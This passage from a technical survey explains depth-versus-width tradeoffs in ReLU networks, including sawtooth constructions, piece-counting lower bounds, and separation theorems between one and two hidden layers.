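|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 314 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 9,702 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 56 | 1,251,293,187,152 | 31 | 4 |

For ten inputs, using two fewer hidden layers raises the number of units from 31 to about 1.25 trillion. Zimmermann adds that finding the weights is computationally intractable for large N.

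These widths are upper bounds from one construction, and smaller networks exist in some cases. For four inputs, the tournament also has two hidden layers but needs only 9 units instead of 325. For five inputs, counting the distinct maxima in Bakaev and colleagues' formula shows that layers of 21 and 11 units are enough.

Converting a whole network takes more units, because Wang and Sun's formula may need many maxima. According to Bakaev and colleagues, the best known upper bound on the number of maxima is of order p^(n+1), where p is the number of different affine functions among the pieces. For n = 5 inputs and p = 5 million, the bound is about 10⁴⁰ copies of a network for MAX_6. By comparison, the widest layer in Villani and Schoots's conversion to three hidden layers has about 10 million units.

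### How small the network could be

The proved lower bounds are far below these numbers. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) shows that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of at least about d²/8 to compute the maximum of d inputs exactly, even if the inputs all lie between 0 and 1. For 100 inputs, the bound is 1,224 units.

The proof uses the fact that MAX_d has a crease wherever two inputs tie for the largest value, so it has d(d − 1)/2 creases, one for each pair of inputs. If the first hidden layer is too narrow, it lacks the creases for many of these pairs. A theorem about graphs then guarantees that there are three inputs for which the layer lacks all three creases. Setting every other input to a suitable, very low value keeps each first-layer unit either on or off while those three inputs vary. The first hidden layer then merges with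 the next affine map, leaving a network with one hidden layer that computes MAX_3, which is impossible.

A sharper bound by Lu, which Zimmermann cites, applies only to the first hidden layer. It requires at least 32 units there for ten inputs, so Zimmermann's 56 is not far from the minimum. Zimmermann found no lower bound for the second layer that grows with the number of inputs. No proof yet rules out a second layer of modest size for the maximum, although certain other functions do need exponential width with only two hidden layers.

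The requirement of exact equality may account for much of the network's size. Safran and colleagues had earlier shown that two hidden layers of width order d² can approximate the maximum arbitrarily well on average, for inputs with a continuous distribution. Greater accuracy requires larger weights but no more units.

Safran's lower bound also covers deeper networks. With L hidden layers, the width must be at least

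0.1 × d^(1 + 1/(2^(L−1) − 1)),

provided that L + 1 is at most log₂(log₂ d). The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four. The condition on d is demanding, since the bound for three hidden layers applies only from 65,536 inputs, where it requires a width of about 264,000. The bound always grows faster than d for a fixed number of hidden layers, but it never becomes exponential, so it can't show that the trillion units in Zimmermann's network are necessary.

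## How stacked layers multiply bends: the sawtooth functions

Nobody has proved that two hidden layers need exponentially many units to compute the maximum of many numbers. Proving the same need for certain functions of a single number takes only a few lines. These functions have sawtooth graphs, which a deep network produces by repeatedly folding the input interval in half.

### Folding an interval

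Two ReLU units are enough to compute the tent map

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

For x between 0 and ½ the second unit is off, so T(x) = 2x. For x between ½ and 1 both units are on, so T(x) = 2x − 4(x − ½) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

Applying T to its own output gives T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) goes from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces the whole tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) goes back from 1 to 0, so T(T(x)) traces the tent again in reverse. T(T(x)) therefore has two teeth made of four straight pieces. Applying T a third time gives four teeth and eight pieces.

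| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T once | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| T twice | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| T three times | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The function Sₖ applies T k times. Between 0 and 1 it has 2ᵏ pieces, each with slope 2ᵏ or −2ᵏ. Each application takes one hidden layer of two units, because the affine map that ends one tent merges with the affine map that begins the next. For example, if the first layer outputs h₁ and h₂, the second computes max(0, 2h₁ − 4h₂) and max(0, 2h₁ − 4h₂ − ½).

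Montúfar and colleagues compare such layers to folding. When earlier layers fold several parts of the input space together, whatever a later layer computes on the folded space is repeated in each of those parts. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) gives a simple case in which a function g on the interval from 0 to 1 is symmetric about ½. Then g(Sₖ(x)) consists of 2ᵏ copies of g side by side, so 40 extra units can repeat a pattern about a million times.

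### Counting pieces

In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit bends the output at at most one point, so a layer of n units gives at most n + 1 pieces.

In a deeper network, suppose the outputs of one hidden layer are all straight on some interval. On that interval, a unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of straight lines, which is also straight. The sum crosses zero at most once, so the unit adds at most one bend. A layer of w units therefore cuts the interval into at most w + 1 pieces, and L hidden layers of width w give at most (w + 1)ᴸ pieces. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, uses the slightly looser bound (2w)ᴸ. Both bounds have the width in the base and the number of layers in the exponent.

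With k = 20, the deep network has 40 units in 20 hidden layers, and its function has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 units to compute the same function, and the one-input construction given earlier does it with 1,048,576.

Networks of intermediate depth can also compute S₂₀. S₂₀ is S₁₀ applied twice, and one hidden layer of 1,024 units can compute S₁₀, so two such layers compute S₂₀. The table compares the size of such networks with the minimum that the piece count allows.

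| Hidden layers | Units that are enough for S₂₀ | Units needed at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 128 | 124 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |

Adding the second hidden layer reduces the number of units by far the most, but the number needed with two layers still grows exponentially with k. S₁₀₀ needs 200 units with 100 hidden layers and more than 2 × 10¹⁵ with two. Brunck and colleagues' theorem guarantees an exact equivalent with two hidden layers, but that network is therefore sometimes too large to build.

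### Why approximation fails too

Allowing some error doesn't help much. S₂₀ has 524,288 teeth. If a network with a single hidden layer has fewer hidden units than that, its output is a straight line across at least one whole tooth. The tooth goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the line must miss it by at least ½ somewhere. The constant function ½, which needs no hidden units, is never off by more than ½.

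The average error is also large. Across one tooth, the best straight line is the horizontal one at height ½, with an average error of ¼. A function with p pieces has p − 1 bends, so it is straight across all but p − 1 of the teeth at most. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* uses this argument to bound the average error over the whole interval, which for Sₖ comes to at least

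¼ − (p − 1)/2^(k+1).

For S₂₀ and a single hidden layer of 100,000 units, this is about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the constant ½.

Telgarsky's 2015 proof turns the problem into classification. The 2ᵏ points 0, 1/2ᵏ, 2/2ᵏ and so on are labeled alternately 0 and 1, and Sₖ equals the label at every point. Any other function classifies a point as 1 if its value there is at least ½, and as 0 otherwise.

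A straight piece crosses the height ½ at most once. Even if the function may jump between pieces, p pieces allow at most 2p − 1 changes of answer, so the points fall into at most 2p groups of neighbours that all receive the same answer. The groups with one or two points contain at most 4p points between them. In every larger group the labels alternate while the answer stays the same, so at least a third of the points are misclassified. The overall error rate is therefore at least

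(2ᵏ − 4p)/(3 × 2ᵏ).

With k = 20 and one hidden layer of 100,000 units, more than 20% of the points are misclassified.

### Telgarsky's theorems and a sharper gap

Telgarsky proved in 2015 that for any positive integers k, l and m with m ≤ 2^((k−3)/l − 1), there are 2ᵏ labelled points between 0 and 1 such that some ReLU network with 2k layers of two nodes classifies them all correctly, but every ReLU network with l layers of at most m nodes misclassifies at least one sixth of them.

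These layers include the output, which is a ReLU unit, so an ordinary network with L hidden layers counts as having L + 1 layers. The deep network has 2k layers rather than k because Telgarsky puts an extra ReLU after each tent. The extra ReLU makes the tent zero outside the interval from 0 to 1 and leaves it unchanged inside. Since every tent has the same weights, a recurrent network, which feeds its output back as its next input, can compute the same function with three distinct nodes used k times.

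The stated condition is stricter than necessary for shallow networks. For k = 20 and one hidden layer (l = 2), the theorem covers widths up to 181. Counting the pieces directly gives the same error of one sixth for any width up to 131,071.

The 2016 theorem concerns approximation and allows any number of inputs, d. For every k ≥ 1 and d ≥ 1, there is a function f, computed by a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers, 3k³ + 12 nodes and 4 + d distinct parameters, such that every function g computed by a ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ nodes satisfies

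average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the unit cube ≥ 1/64.

The function f is a sawtooth of the first input, with T applied k³ + 4 times. The theorem also covers shallow networks of what Telgarsky calls semi-algebraic gates, which are units that compute a polynomial on each of a limited number of regions with polynomial boundaries. These include the units that take a maximum in many image classifiers. The limit on the number of nodes is lower for more complicated gates. The same error bound holds for a sum of t decision trees with at most 2^(k³)/t nodes each.

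For small k, this theorem doesn't show that depth saves nodes. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 nodes, while the shallow networks that the theorem rules out have at most 1,024. The deep network has fewer nodes than this limit only when k is at least 13. At k = 13, it has 6,603 nodes in 4,402 layers, and the limit is 8,192 nodes.

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* proves a much larger gap for ReLU networks. For every k, a network with k² hidden layers and k³ units can compute some functions that require at least ½k^(k+1) − 1 units in any network with at most k hidden layers.

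| k | Deep network | Units needed with at most k hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 units in 9 hidden layers | 40 |
| 5 | 125 units in 25 hidden layers | 7,812 |
| 10 | 1,000 units in 100 hidden layers | about 50 billion |

The construction replaces the tent with a zigzag of k pieces, which takes k units in one hidden layer. Applying the zigzag k² times in a row gives k^(k²) pieces. Counting pieces as before then gives the lower bound. A similar gap remains if the shallow network only has to be close to the function on average.

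The zigzags' bends don't need to be evenly spaced, and each layer can use a different zigzag. The hard functions therefore form a continuous family with many adjustable numbers. The 2015 result covered only a countable list of functions, which Telgarsky had noted as a weakness.

### From sawtooths to smooth functions

Sawtooths are also useful for approximating smooth functions, though few applications need a million identical teeth. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) starts by approximating x².

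Take the chain of straight lines that approximated this function earlier, with its marks a distance h apart. Midway between two neighbouring marks, the line is h²/4 above the curve, wherever on the graph they are. Adding a new mark at each midpoint therefore lowers the chain of lines by h²/4 at every midpoint and by nothing at the old marks. The correction is a sawtooth. Starting from the single line y = x, m rounds of correction give

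x − S₁(x)/4 − S₂(x)/4² − … − Sₘ(x)/4ᵐ,

which is within 1/4^(m+1) of x² at every point between 0 and 1.

A deep network already computes S₁, S₂ and so on in successive layers. One more unit per layer can carry the running total forward, since that total is never negative, so m hidden layers of three units are enough. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a similar network of width at most 5. The next table compares the network with three units per layer to the earlier one-layer construction, whose error is 1/(4n²) with n units.

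| Largest error allowed | One hidden layer | Sawtooth network |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 16 units | 12 units in 4 layers |
| 10⁻⁶ | 500 units | 27 units in 9 layers |
| 10⁻¹² | 500,000 units | 57 units in 19 layers |

Depth saves almost nothing at an error of one in a thousand, but the saving grows with the accuracy required. The accuracy in the last row exceeds the roughly seven digits that an ordinary 32-bit number can hold.

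Yarotsky also proves a lower bound for every function with a continuous second derivative, apart from affine ones. Such a function is curved along some line segment. If a network's output has p pieces along that segment, at least one piece covers 1/p of its length or more, and a straight line misses a curve by an amount that grows with the square of the length. An error of ε therefore requires at least about ε^(−1/2) pieces. Combined with the piece count, this means that a network with L hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2L)) units. For x², increasing the depth as ε shrinks reduces this to the order of log(1/ε). (Yarotsky counts the input and output as layers too, so "depth L" there means L − 2 hidden layers.)

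A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products, as shown earlier, and therefore polynomials. To approximate a general smooth function, Yarotsky divides the input space into small cells and blends polynomials that fit the function locally. For d inputs and s bounded derivatives, this takes on the order of ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε) units and depth of order log(1/ε).

With many inputs, this result doesn't show much benefit from depth. The deep construction uses fewer units than Yarotsky's lower bound for L hidden layers only if d/s is less than 1/(2L). For ten inputs and one hidden layer, that requires a function with more than 20 bounded derivatives. For smoothness up to (d + 3)/2, the result of Mao, Siegel and Xu described earlier shows that about ε^(−d/s) units in one hidden layer are enough, so the deep construction saves no units there.

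### Steep slopes and large weights

A common objection to the sawtooth theorems is that the functions are contrived. Telgarsky noted in 2015 that Sₖ has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 2ᵏ. For k = 20, moving the input by less than a millionth can take the output from 0 to 1, so even if the input is known to six decimal places, the output could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Stretching the inputs by 2²⁰ reduces the slope to 1, so steepness alone doesn't make the function artificial. The stretched function is the distance from x to the nearest even number, for x between 0 and 1,048,576. It equals 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd numbers. Telling odd numbers from even ones is a natural task, although it requires responding to a difference of 1 between inputs across a very large range.

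Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, make the objection more precise by measuring networks by the size of their weights instead of the number of units. Layers can have any width, but in each hidden layer after the first, the absolute values of the weights into a unit may add up to at most 1. The network's size is then the sum of the absolute values of its output weights. For ReLU networks with one input, they prove that extra depth can reduce this sum by at most a constant factor, however many layers there are.

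For the sawtooth, this removes the advantage of depth. With one hidden layer, each of the 2ᵏ − 1 bends changes the slope by 2 × 2ᵏ, so the cost is about 2 × 4ᵏ. By the theorem, the cost grows at least in proportion to 4ᵏ at any depth. The 40-unit network avoids large individual weights only because its layers multiply one another's effect. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that many separation results for rapidly oscillating functions depend on this multiplication across layers. The gap in the number of units remains, but keeping this cost small during training gives little reason to prefer the deep sawtooth network.

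The network also can't place its many teeth independently, because it has few adjustable numbers. Telgarsky proved in 2016 that networks as large as those in the main theorem, which fit about 2^(k³) regularly alternating labels, fail on far fewer random ones. With random labels on roughly k⁹ points, very probably no choice of weights classifies more than three quarters of the points correctly.

### What small changes do to the teeth

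When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, the number of pieces fell sharply. Their evidence is one plotted example, and the noise is not very small, since its standard deviation is a fifth of the tent's bias of ½.

The loss occurs because a piece gains a bend in the next layer only if it crosses the height ½. Noise can lower a peak or raise a valley so that some pieces no longer cross it. Noise can also push values below zero, where both units of the next tent are off and the output is flat.

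How many pieces remain after the weights change depends on the kind of change. Suppose every tent has weights c and −2c instead of 2 and −4, with c between 1 and 2. After k layers, every piece has slope cᵏ or −cᵏ, so the graph climbs and falls a total distance of cᵏ. No piece can cover a height of more than c/2, so there must be at least 2c^(k−1) pieces. With c = 1.9 and k = 20, this minimum is still about 396,000. With c = 1, the tent reaches only ½, so applying it again changes nothing, and any number of layers gives two pieces.

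Montúfar and colleagues' point that a small enough change preserves every region is true here too, but to keep all 1,048,576 pieces, c can't fall more than about four millionths below 2. The continuous family of zigzags doesn't contradict this, because moving the bends along the interval keeps every peak and valley at exactly the right height, while random noise changes those heights.

*Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) studies more generally which functions develop exponentially many oscillations when applied repeatedly. It uses fixed points and cycles, in which a value returns to where it started after several applications. For example, the tent map takes 2/7 to 4/7, then to 6/7, then back to 2/7. With c = 1 there are no such cycles, because every value stops changing after the first application.

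The separation theorems hold despite this fragility because they are about the network with exact weights. But if most small changes to the weights remove most of the teeth, the existence of a sawtooth network is little evidence that a trained network of the same shape needs an enormous shallow one to match it. The region counts reported earlier also weaken that inference, because the trained deep networks had no more regions than one hidden layer of the same size could produce.

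Yarotsky's network for x² contains the same sawtooths but is much less fragile. An error in an early tent only doubles with each later layer, while the network divides Sₛ by 4ˢ. So if every tent is wrong by at most δ, the errors in the final sum add up to less than δ. The network's slope also never exceeds 2. However, depth saves many units only at high accuracy, and an output error of 10⁻⁶ generally requires tents accurate to about 10⁻⁶.

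## Functions of many inputs that need two hidden layers rather than one

The sawtooth theorems compare shallow networks with networks of dozens or hundreds of layers. When a function has many inputs, one extra hidden layer can make an exponential difference. Since Brunck and colleagues proved in October 2026 that every ReLU network has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers, the results below concern the remaining step, from two hidden layers to one.

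### The theorem of Eldan and Shamir

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved the first such theorem for continuous inputs. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, there are a function g and a probability distribution of inputs such that

- some network with two hidden layers, of width at most a constant times d^(19/4), computes g
- every network with one hidden layer of at most c·e^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c.

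Here c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d. The theorem sets no limit on the weights, and it covers ReLU, sigmoid and threshold units. The units in the single hidden layer may have different activations, chosen to suit g.

The target g depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin. Eldan and Shamir mark out thin shells between the distances α√d and 2α√d, where α is a large constant. The number of shells is proportional to d², and the thickness of each is proportional to d^(−3/2). The target is close to +1 on some shells, −1 on others and 0 everywhere else, and it changes steeply but continuously between these values. Because the shells get thinner as d grows, the target oscillates faster.

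The distribution of inputs also depends only on the distance from the origin, and its tail is so heavy that the average distance is infinite. For large d, about one input in 50 lies more than 10√d from the origin, and about one in 500 lies more than 100√d away.

The error c doesn't shrink as d grows, but it may be small. Only about 0.1/α of the inputs fall among the shells, so a network that always outputs 0 has an error of at most about 0.1/α. The theorem therefore rules out only very good approximations by a narrow hidden layer.

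### Why two hidden layers are enough

The squared length of x is x₁² + … + x_d². One hidden layer can approximate the square of each coordinate with a chain of line segments, as shown earlier, and the next affine map adds the d approximations. For the input (3, 4), the approximations are about 9 and 16, and their sum is about 25.

The second hidden layer then approximates a function of one number, which takes one more chain. In the example, it maps 25 to the target's value at distance 5. Both layers need only polynomially many units.

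A single hidden layer has to build the same function by adding ridge functions. Each varies in only one direction, whereas the target varies equally in all directions.

### Thin tubes in frequency space

Eldan and Shamir turn this contrast into a proof by treating each function as a mixture of waves. Each wave corresponds to a point in a d-dimensional frequency space. The point's distance from the origin is the wave's frequency, and its direction from the origin is the direction in which the wave varies.

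A hidden unit depends on a single weighted sum v·x, so its output doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to v. If the output is written as a sum of waves, their frequency vectors therefore all lie on the line through the origin in the direction v. For a hidden layer of k units, the frequency vectors lie on at most k such lines, whatever the activations.

The distribution of inputs thickens these lines. If its density is φ², the mean squared error between f and g is the total squared difference between fφ and gφ. Multiplying a function by φ blurs its Fourier transform, replacing each point with a copy of φ's Fourier transform. Eldan and Shamir chose φ so that this copy is a solid ball of volume 1, which has a radius of about 0.24√d. Each line therefore becomes a tube of that radius, and nothing lies outside the tubes. This choice of φ also causes the heavy tail.

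In many dimensions, a tube covers almost none of a sphere. If a sphere around the origin has twice the tube's radius, the tube covers about 13% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 10⁻³¹ of it in 100 dimensions. The fraction is even smaller for larger spheres.

The function gφ depends only on the distance from the origin, so its Fourier transform is the same in every direction. On each of these spheres, k tubes can contain only a tiny share of the transform unless k is exponentially large, and the part outside the tubes counts as error.

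It remains to show that a substantial part of gφ lies outside the small central ball that the tubes largely cover. Thin shells have sharp edges, which require high frequencies, and at least a quarter of each shell's contribution lies outside the ball. These contributions might cancel, so Eldan and Shamir choose the sign of each shell at random. On average, the cross terms vanish and the contributions add up, so at least one choice of signs works, though the proof doesn't identify which.

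### Shorter proofs on spheres and for Gaussian inputs

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gave a much shorter proof for a fully explicit function. The input consists of two vectors x and x′, each spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is

sin(πd³ x·x′).

A network with two hidden layers can again approximate the function by using squares. Both vectors have length 1, so x·x′ = ‖x + x′‖²/2 − 1. The first hidden layer approximates this number, and the second applies the sine to it. A width of 16πd⁵/ε is enough for a maximum error of ε.

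For one hidden layer, Daniely splits the target into components, one for each polynomial degree. A polynomial of degree k changes sign at most k times, so it can't follow a sine with many more than k half-waves. A large part of the target therefore has degree d² or more. A single unit overlaps with this part only very slightly, by at most the unit's size divided by √N, where N is the number of independent patterns of degree d² on the sphere. N grows faster than exponentially with d.

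A unit with huge weights could make up for its tiny overlap, so this proof needs a limit on the weights. Daniely allows weights up to 2ᵈ. Under that limit, a network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows as 2 to a power of order d log d to reach a mean squared error of 1/(50e²π²), or about 0.00027. For comparison, always outputting 0 gives an error of about 0.5.

Daniely's formulas establish an advantage for the second hidden layer at d = 50, but not at d = 20. For d = 20, the lower bound for a network with one hidden layer is about 3 units. For d = 50, it is more than 5 × 10¹⁷, while the construction with two hidden layers needs a width of about 10¹² for the same accuracy. Even the deeper network, at least as constructed, is too large to be practical.

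*Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) extends this approach to inputs that are independent standard Gaussians. The target function is sin(4π√d‖x‖²), where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If d is even, the fixed error is small enough and the weights are of moderate size, one hidden layer needs a width of order 2^(d/4), up to polynomial factors. Two hidden layers need a width of order d^(5/2)(d + log(1/ε))/ε. The proofs are checked in Lean.

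Rotation doesn't change the target, so only the average of each unit over all rotations can help to approximate it. At degree n, this average involves the mean of V₁ⁿ, where V₁ is one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere. V₁ is typically about 1/√d in size, so its high powers are very small. For n = d, the mean is at most 2^(−d/2), and the square root of this bound gives the 2^(d/4) in the theorem.

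### Balls, ellipsoids and folded waves

The indicator of a ball, which is 1 if ‖x‖ is at most 1 and 0 otherwise, is a more natural function to compute than a rapidly oscillating function of the length. Computing it amounts to checking whether two points are close together. Safran and Shamir (2016) proved in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* that, under a suitable input distribution, one hidden layer needs exponential width to approximate it with a mean squared error below a constant times 1/d⁴. Two hidden layers can reach an error of δ with a width of order d²/δ. The lower bound also holds for the indicator of any ellipsoid.

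The proof reuses Eldan and Shamir's theorem. Their target is a signed sum of about d² shells, each a larger ball minus a smaller one. Suppose narrow networks could approximate every ball with mean squared error ε. Placing about 2d² of them side by side would give a one-hidden-layer network that approximates the target with a root-mean-square error of at most about 2d²√ε. By the original theorem, this error can't fall below a constant, so ε must be at least of order 1/d⁴.

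Safran and Shamir also trained networks to recognise the unit ball in 100 dimensions, using 500,000 examples. A network with two hidden layers, of 100 and 20 units, and about 10,000 parameters did clearly better than one with a single hidden layer of 800 units and about 80,000 parameters. The theorem doesn't fully explain this result, because the experiment used a different input distribution, with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, and training may have missed good weights for the wide network.

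Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *Depth separation beyond radial functions*, showed that the target need not depend on the length at all. One of their examples is

exp(2πi d²(max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x_d))),

a pair of waves, one cosine and one sine, applied to a sum of ReLUs. Fixing the sign of every coordinate picks out one of 2ᵈ regions, and in each region the function is an ordinary wave that varies along the sum of the positive coordinates. There are therefore about 2ᵈ different wave directions, while each hidden unit supplies one.

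The coordinates are independent and heavy-tailed, and the weights are unrestricted. With N units in one hidden layer, the mean squared error is at least

1 − 1300 N d² (0.75)ᵈ.

Always answering 0 gives an error of exactly 1. With 50 inputs, the lower bound on the error is negative even for a network with a single unit, so it doesn't limit how small the error can be. With 100 inputs, even a network with 100,000 units has an error of at least 0.58.

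### Trading slope against radius and accuracy

All of these targets become steeper as d grows, except the ball, which has a jump. With 100 Gaussian inputs, the input vector typically has a length of about 10, and changing that length by 0.00125 takes Bortolotto and colleagues' function from a peak to a trough. The number of inputs may therefore not be the only source of difficulty.

Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) set out to separate the two in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*. They start from the rescaling described earlier, which can always remove a steep slope. Suppose that, on inputs within distance r of the origin, a function with Lipschitz constant L is hard to approximate with a mean squared error below ε.

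| Change | Slope | Radius of the inputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L | r | ε |
| Divide the output by L | 1 | r | ε/L² |
| Stretch the inputs by L | 1 | rL | ε |

If L grows with d, then after rescaling either the accuracy or the radius must depend on d instead. For example, sin(2πd³‖x‖²)/(2πd³), a rescaled function similar to Daniely's, has slope at most 2 on the unit ball, but its values never exceed 1/(2πd³) in absolute value. With ten inputs, the constant function 0 is within 0.00016 of it everywhere.

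Safran, Eldan and Shamir then asked what happens if slope, radius and accuracy all stay fixed while d grows. For functions of the length alone, the exponential gap disappears. They proved that one hidden layer of width

exp(O(ε⁻⁹ log(d/ε)))

can approximate every such function with slope at most 1 to within ε at every point of the unit ball. For fixed ε this is a power of d. The proof first approximates the target by a polynomial in ‖x‖² whose degree depends only on ε, then shows that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate each power of ‖x‖². Varying in every direction is therefore not enough to make a function hard. It must also be steep, or the required accuracy must be high.

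However, the exponent of d grows as ε⁻⁹, so at ε = 0.1 it is a constant times a billion. Venturi and colleagues reduced ε⁻⁹ to ε⁻⁵, which still leaves a constant times 100,000. They also extended the result from functions of the length to any network with a fixed number of hidden layers and a bound on the total size of the weights into each unit.

If d is fixed instead, the width needed grows only as a power of 1/ε. But no bound can be polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The rescaled sine above is one counterexample, as long as the network's weights stay within an exponential limit. Another is the cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), which has slope 1 and doesn't oscillate. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, a network with one hidden layer needs exponential width to approximate the cone with a root-mean-square error of order 1/d⁶.

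### A hard function in the unit ball

These results left open whether a function that doesn't depend only on the input's length could be hard for one hidden layer when slope, radius and accuracy are all fixed. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) found such a function.

The construction starts with a function that takes two lists of d bits and counts the positions where both have a 1. Its output is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1101 and 1011, both lists have a 1 in the first and last positions, so the count is 2 and the output is 0. Hajnal and colleagues proved in 1993 that a threshold circuit with one hidden layer and weights of limited size needs width exponential in d to compute this function.

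The pairs of lists are the corners of a cube in 2d dimensions. Shrinking the cube to fit inside the unit ball would leave neighbouring corners only about 1/√d apart, and the target would again get steeper as d grows. Safran, Reichman and Valiant avoid this by adding 2d further inputs that the target ignores. These place each of the 2^(2d) pairs at its own point in the ball, at least 0.4 from every other. The positions are assigned at random, so they don't help a network compute the target. The inputs are drawn uniformly from tiny cubes around these points. The target is constant on each tiny cube, and the tiny cubes are at least a fixed distance apart, so the slope stays bounded.

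Two hidden layers of width at most 2d compute the target exactly on these inputs. After rescaling, each bit is between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. For one pair of bits x and y,

max(0, 4x + 4y − 5) − max(0, 4x + 4y − 6)

is 1 if both are near 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding these up gives the count, and the second hidden layer applies a zigzag that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones.

A network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above 1/400 unless its width or the size of its weights is exponential in d. The proof method can raise this bound to nearly 1/16. For comparison, a network that always outputs ½ has an error of 1/4.

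The proof turns a network that is right on most inputs into one that is right on all of them by averaging the outputs of many copies. Each copy receives the two lists scrambled at random in a way that doesn't affect whether the count is odd, such as by reordering the positions. The scrambling merges into each copy's first affine map, so the combined network still has only one hidden layer. If this network were narrow, it could be converted into a threshold circuit that the 1993 theorem rules out.

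### Heavy tails or limited weights

In every row of the next table, two hidden layers need only polynomial width, but one hidden layer needs exponential width to get below the stated error.

| Source | Target | Distribution of inputs | Limit on weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | Thin shells with values +1, −1 and 0 | Heavy-tailed, the same in every direction | None | A constant |
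| Daniely | sin(πd³ x·x′) | Even over two unit spheres | 2ᵈ | About 0.00027 |
| Safran and Shamir | 1 inside a ball or ellipsoid, 0 outside | Heavy-tailed, scaled to fit the target | None | Order 1/d⁴ |
| Venturi and colleagues | A wave applied to a sum of ReLUs | Heavy-tailed, independent coordinates | None | 1/4 |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant | Whether two lists share an odd number of 1s | Tiny cubes inside the unit ball | Less than exponential | 1/400 |
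| Bortolotto and colleagues | sin(4π√d‖x‖²) | Standard Gaussian | Less than exponential | A constant |

Each result assumes either a heavy-tailed input distribution or a limit on the weights. Cutting off the tail of Eldan and Shamir's distribution wouldn't remove the need for a limit. As Safran points out, a ReLU network's output can grow arbitrarily fast, so all of its error might lie in the part that was cut off. Safran's 2026 hierarchy of separations includes one between networks with one and two hidden layers that allows unrestricted weights and uses a bounded set of inputs, but those inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Nobody has yet proved an exponential separation that allows unrestricted weights and keeps the inputs within a polynomial distance of the origin.

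The limit on weights may matter little in practice. Safran, Reichman and Valiant argue that stable gradient descent would take exponentially many steps to reach exponentially large weights. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) shows that, under certain conditions, a network about three times as deep, with polynomial size and weights, can replace one with such large weights. The replacement has more than one hidden layer, though, so it doesn't remove the limits in the table.

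### Why gentle functions on a cube are different

Hsu and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, guarantees that for inputs spread evenly over a cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function with a fixed Lipschitz constant L to a fixed average error ε. This may seem to contradict the results above.

The steep targets do not conflict with that theorem, because its power of d grows with L/ε. If L grows with d, the guaranteed width is no longer polynomial. The same holds for the rescaled versions with gentle slopes and tiny errors.

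Safran, Reichman and Valiant fix both the target's slope and the error, so the difference must come from the distribution. On the cube where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, neighbouring corners are 2 apart, so a function with a small slope can alternate between 0 and 1 from corner to corner. But evenly spread inputs are hardly ever near a corner, so a network can be wrong near all the corners and still have a small average error. In 20 dimensions, only about one input in a million has every coordinate within ½ of −1 or 1. The distribution in the unit ball instead puts every input close to one of the exponentially many points where the answer is hard to compute.

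## What each further layer saves, and the link to circuit complexity

If a second hidden layer can save exponentially many units, a third might save as many again. For a decade after the theorems of Eldan and Shamir and of Telgarsky, nobody could prove this. Safran notes that no exponential gap had been proved between any two fixed numbers of hidden layers if the shallower network had at least two, even when the deeper one had several more. In August 2026, Safran proved such a gap for every number of layers, but the proof uses inputs extremely far from the origin. A theorem from 2020 explains why a proof for more ordinary inputs would be much harder.

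### Where the earlier methods stop

The sawtooth proofs count linear pieces, which gives only modest gaps in network size when the numbers of layers are fixed. With one input, three hidden layers of 100 units produce at most about a million pieces, and two hidden layers of 1,000 units can produce about as many. The gap becomes exponential only if the number of layers grows.

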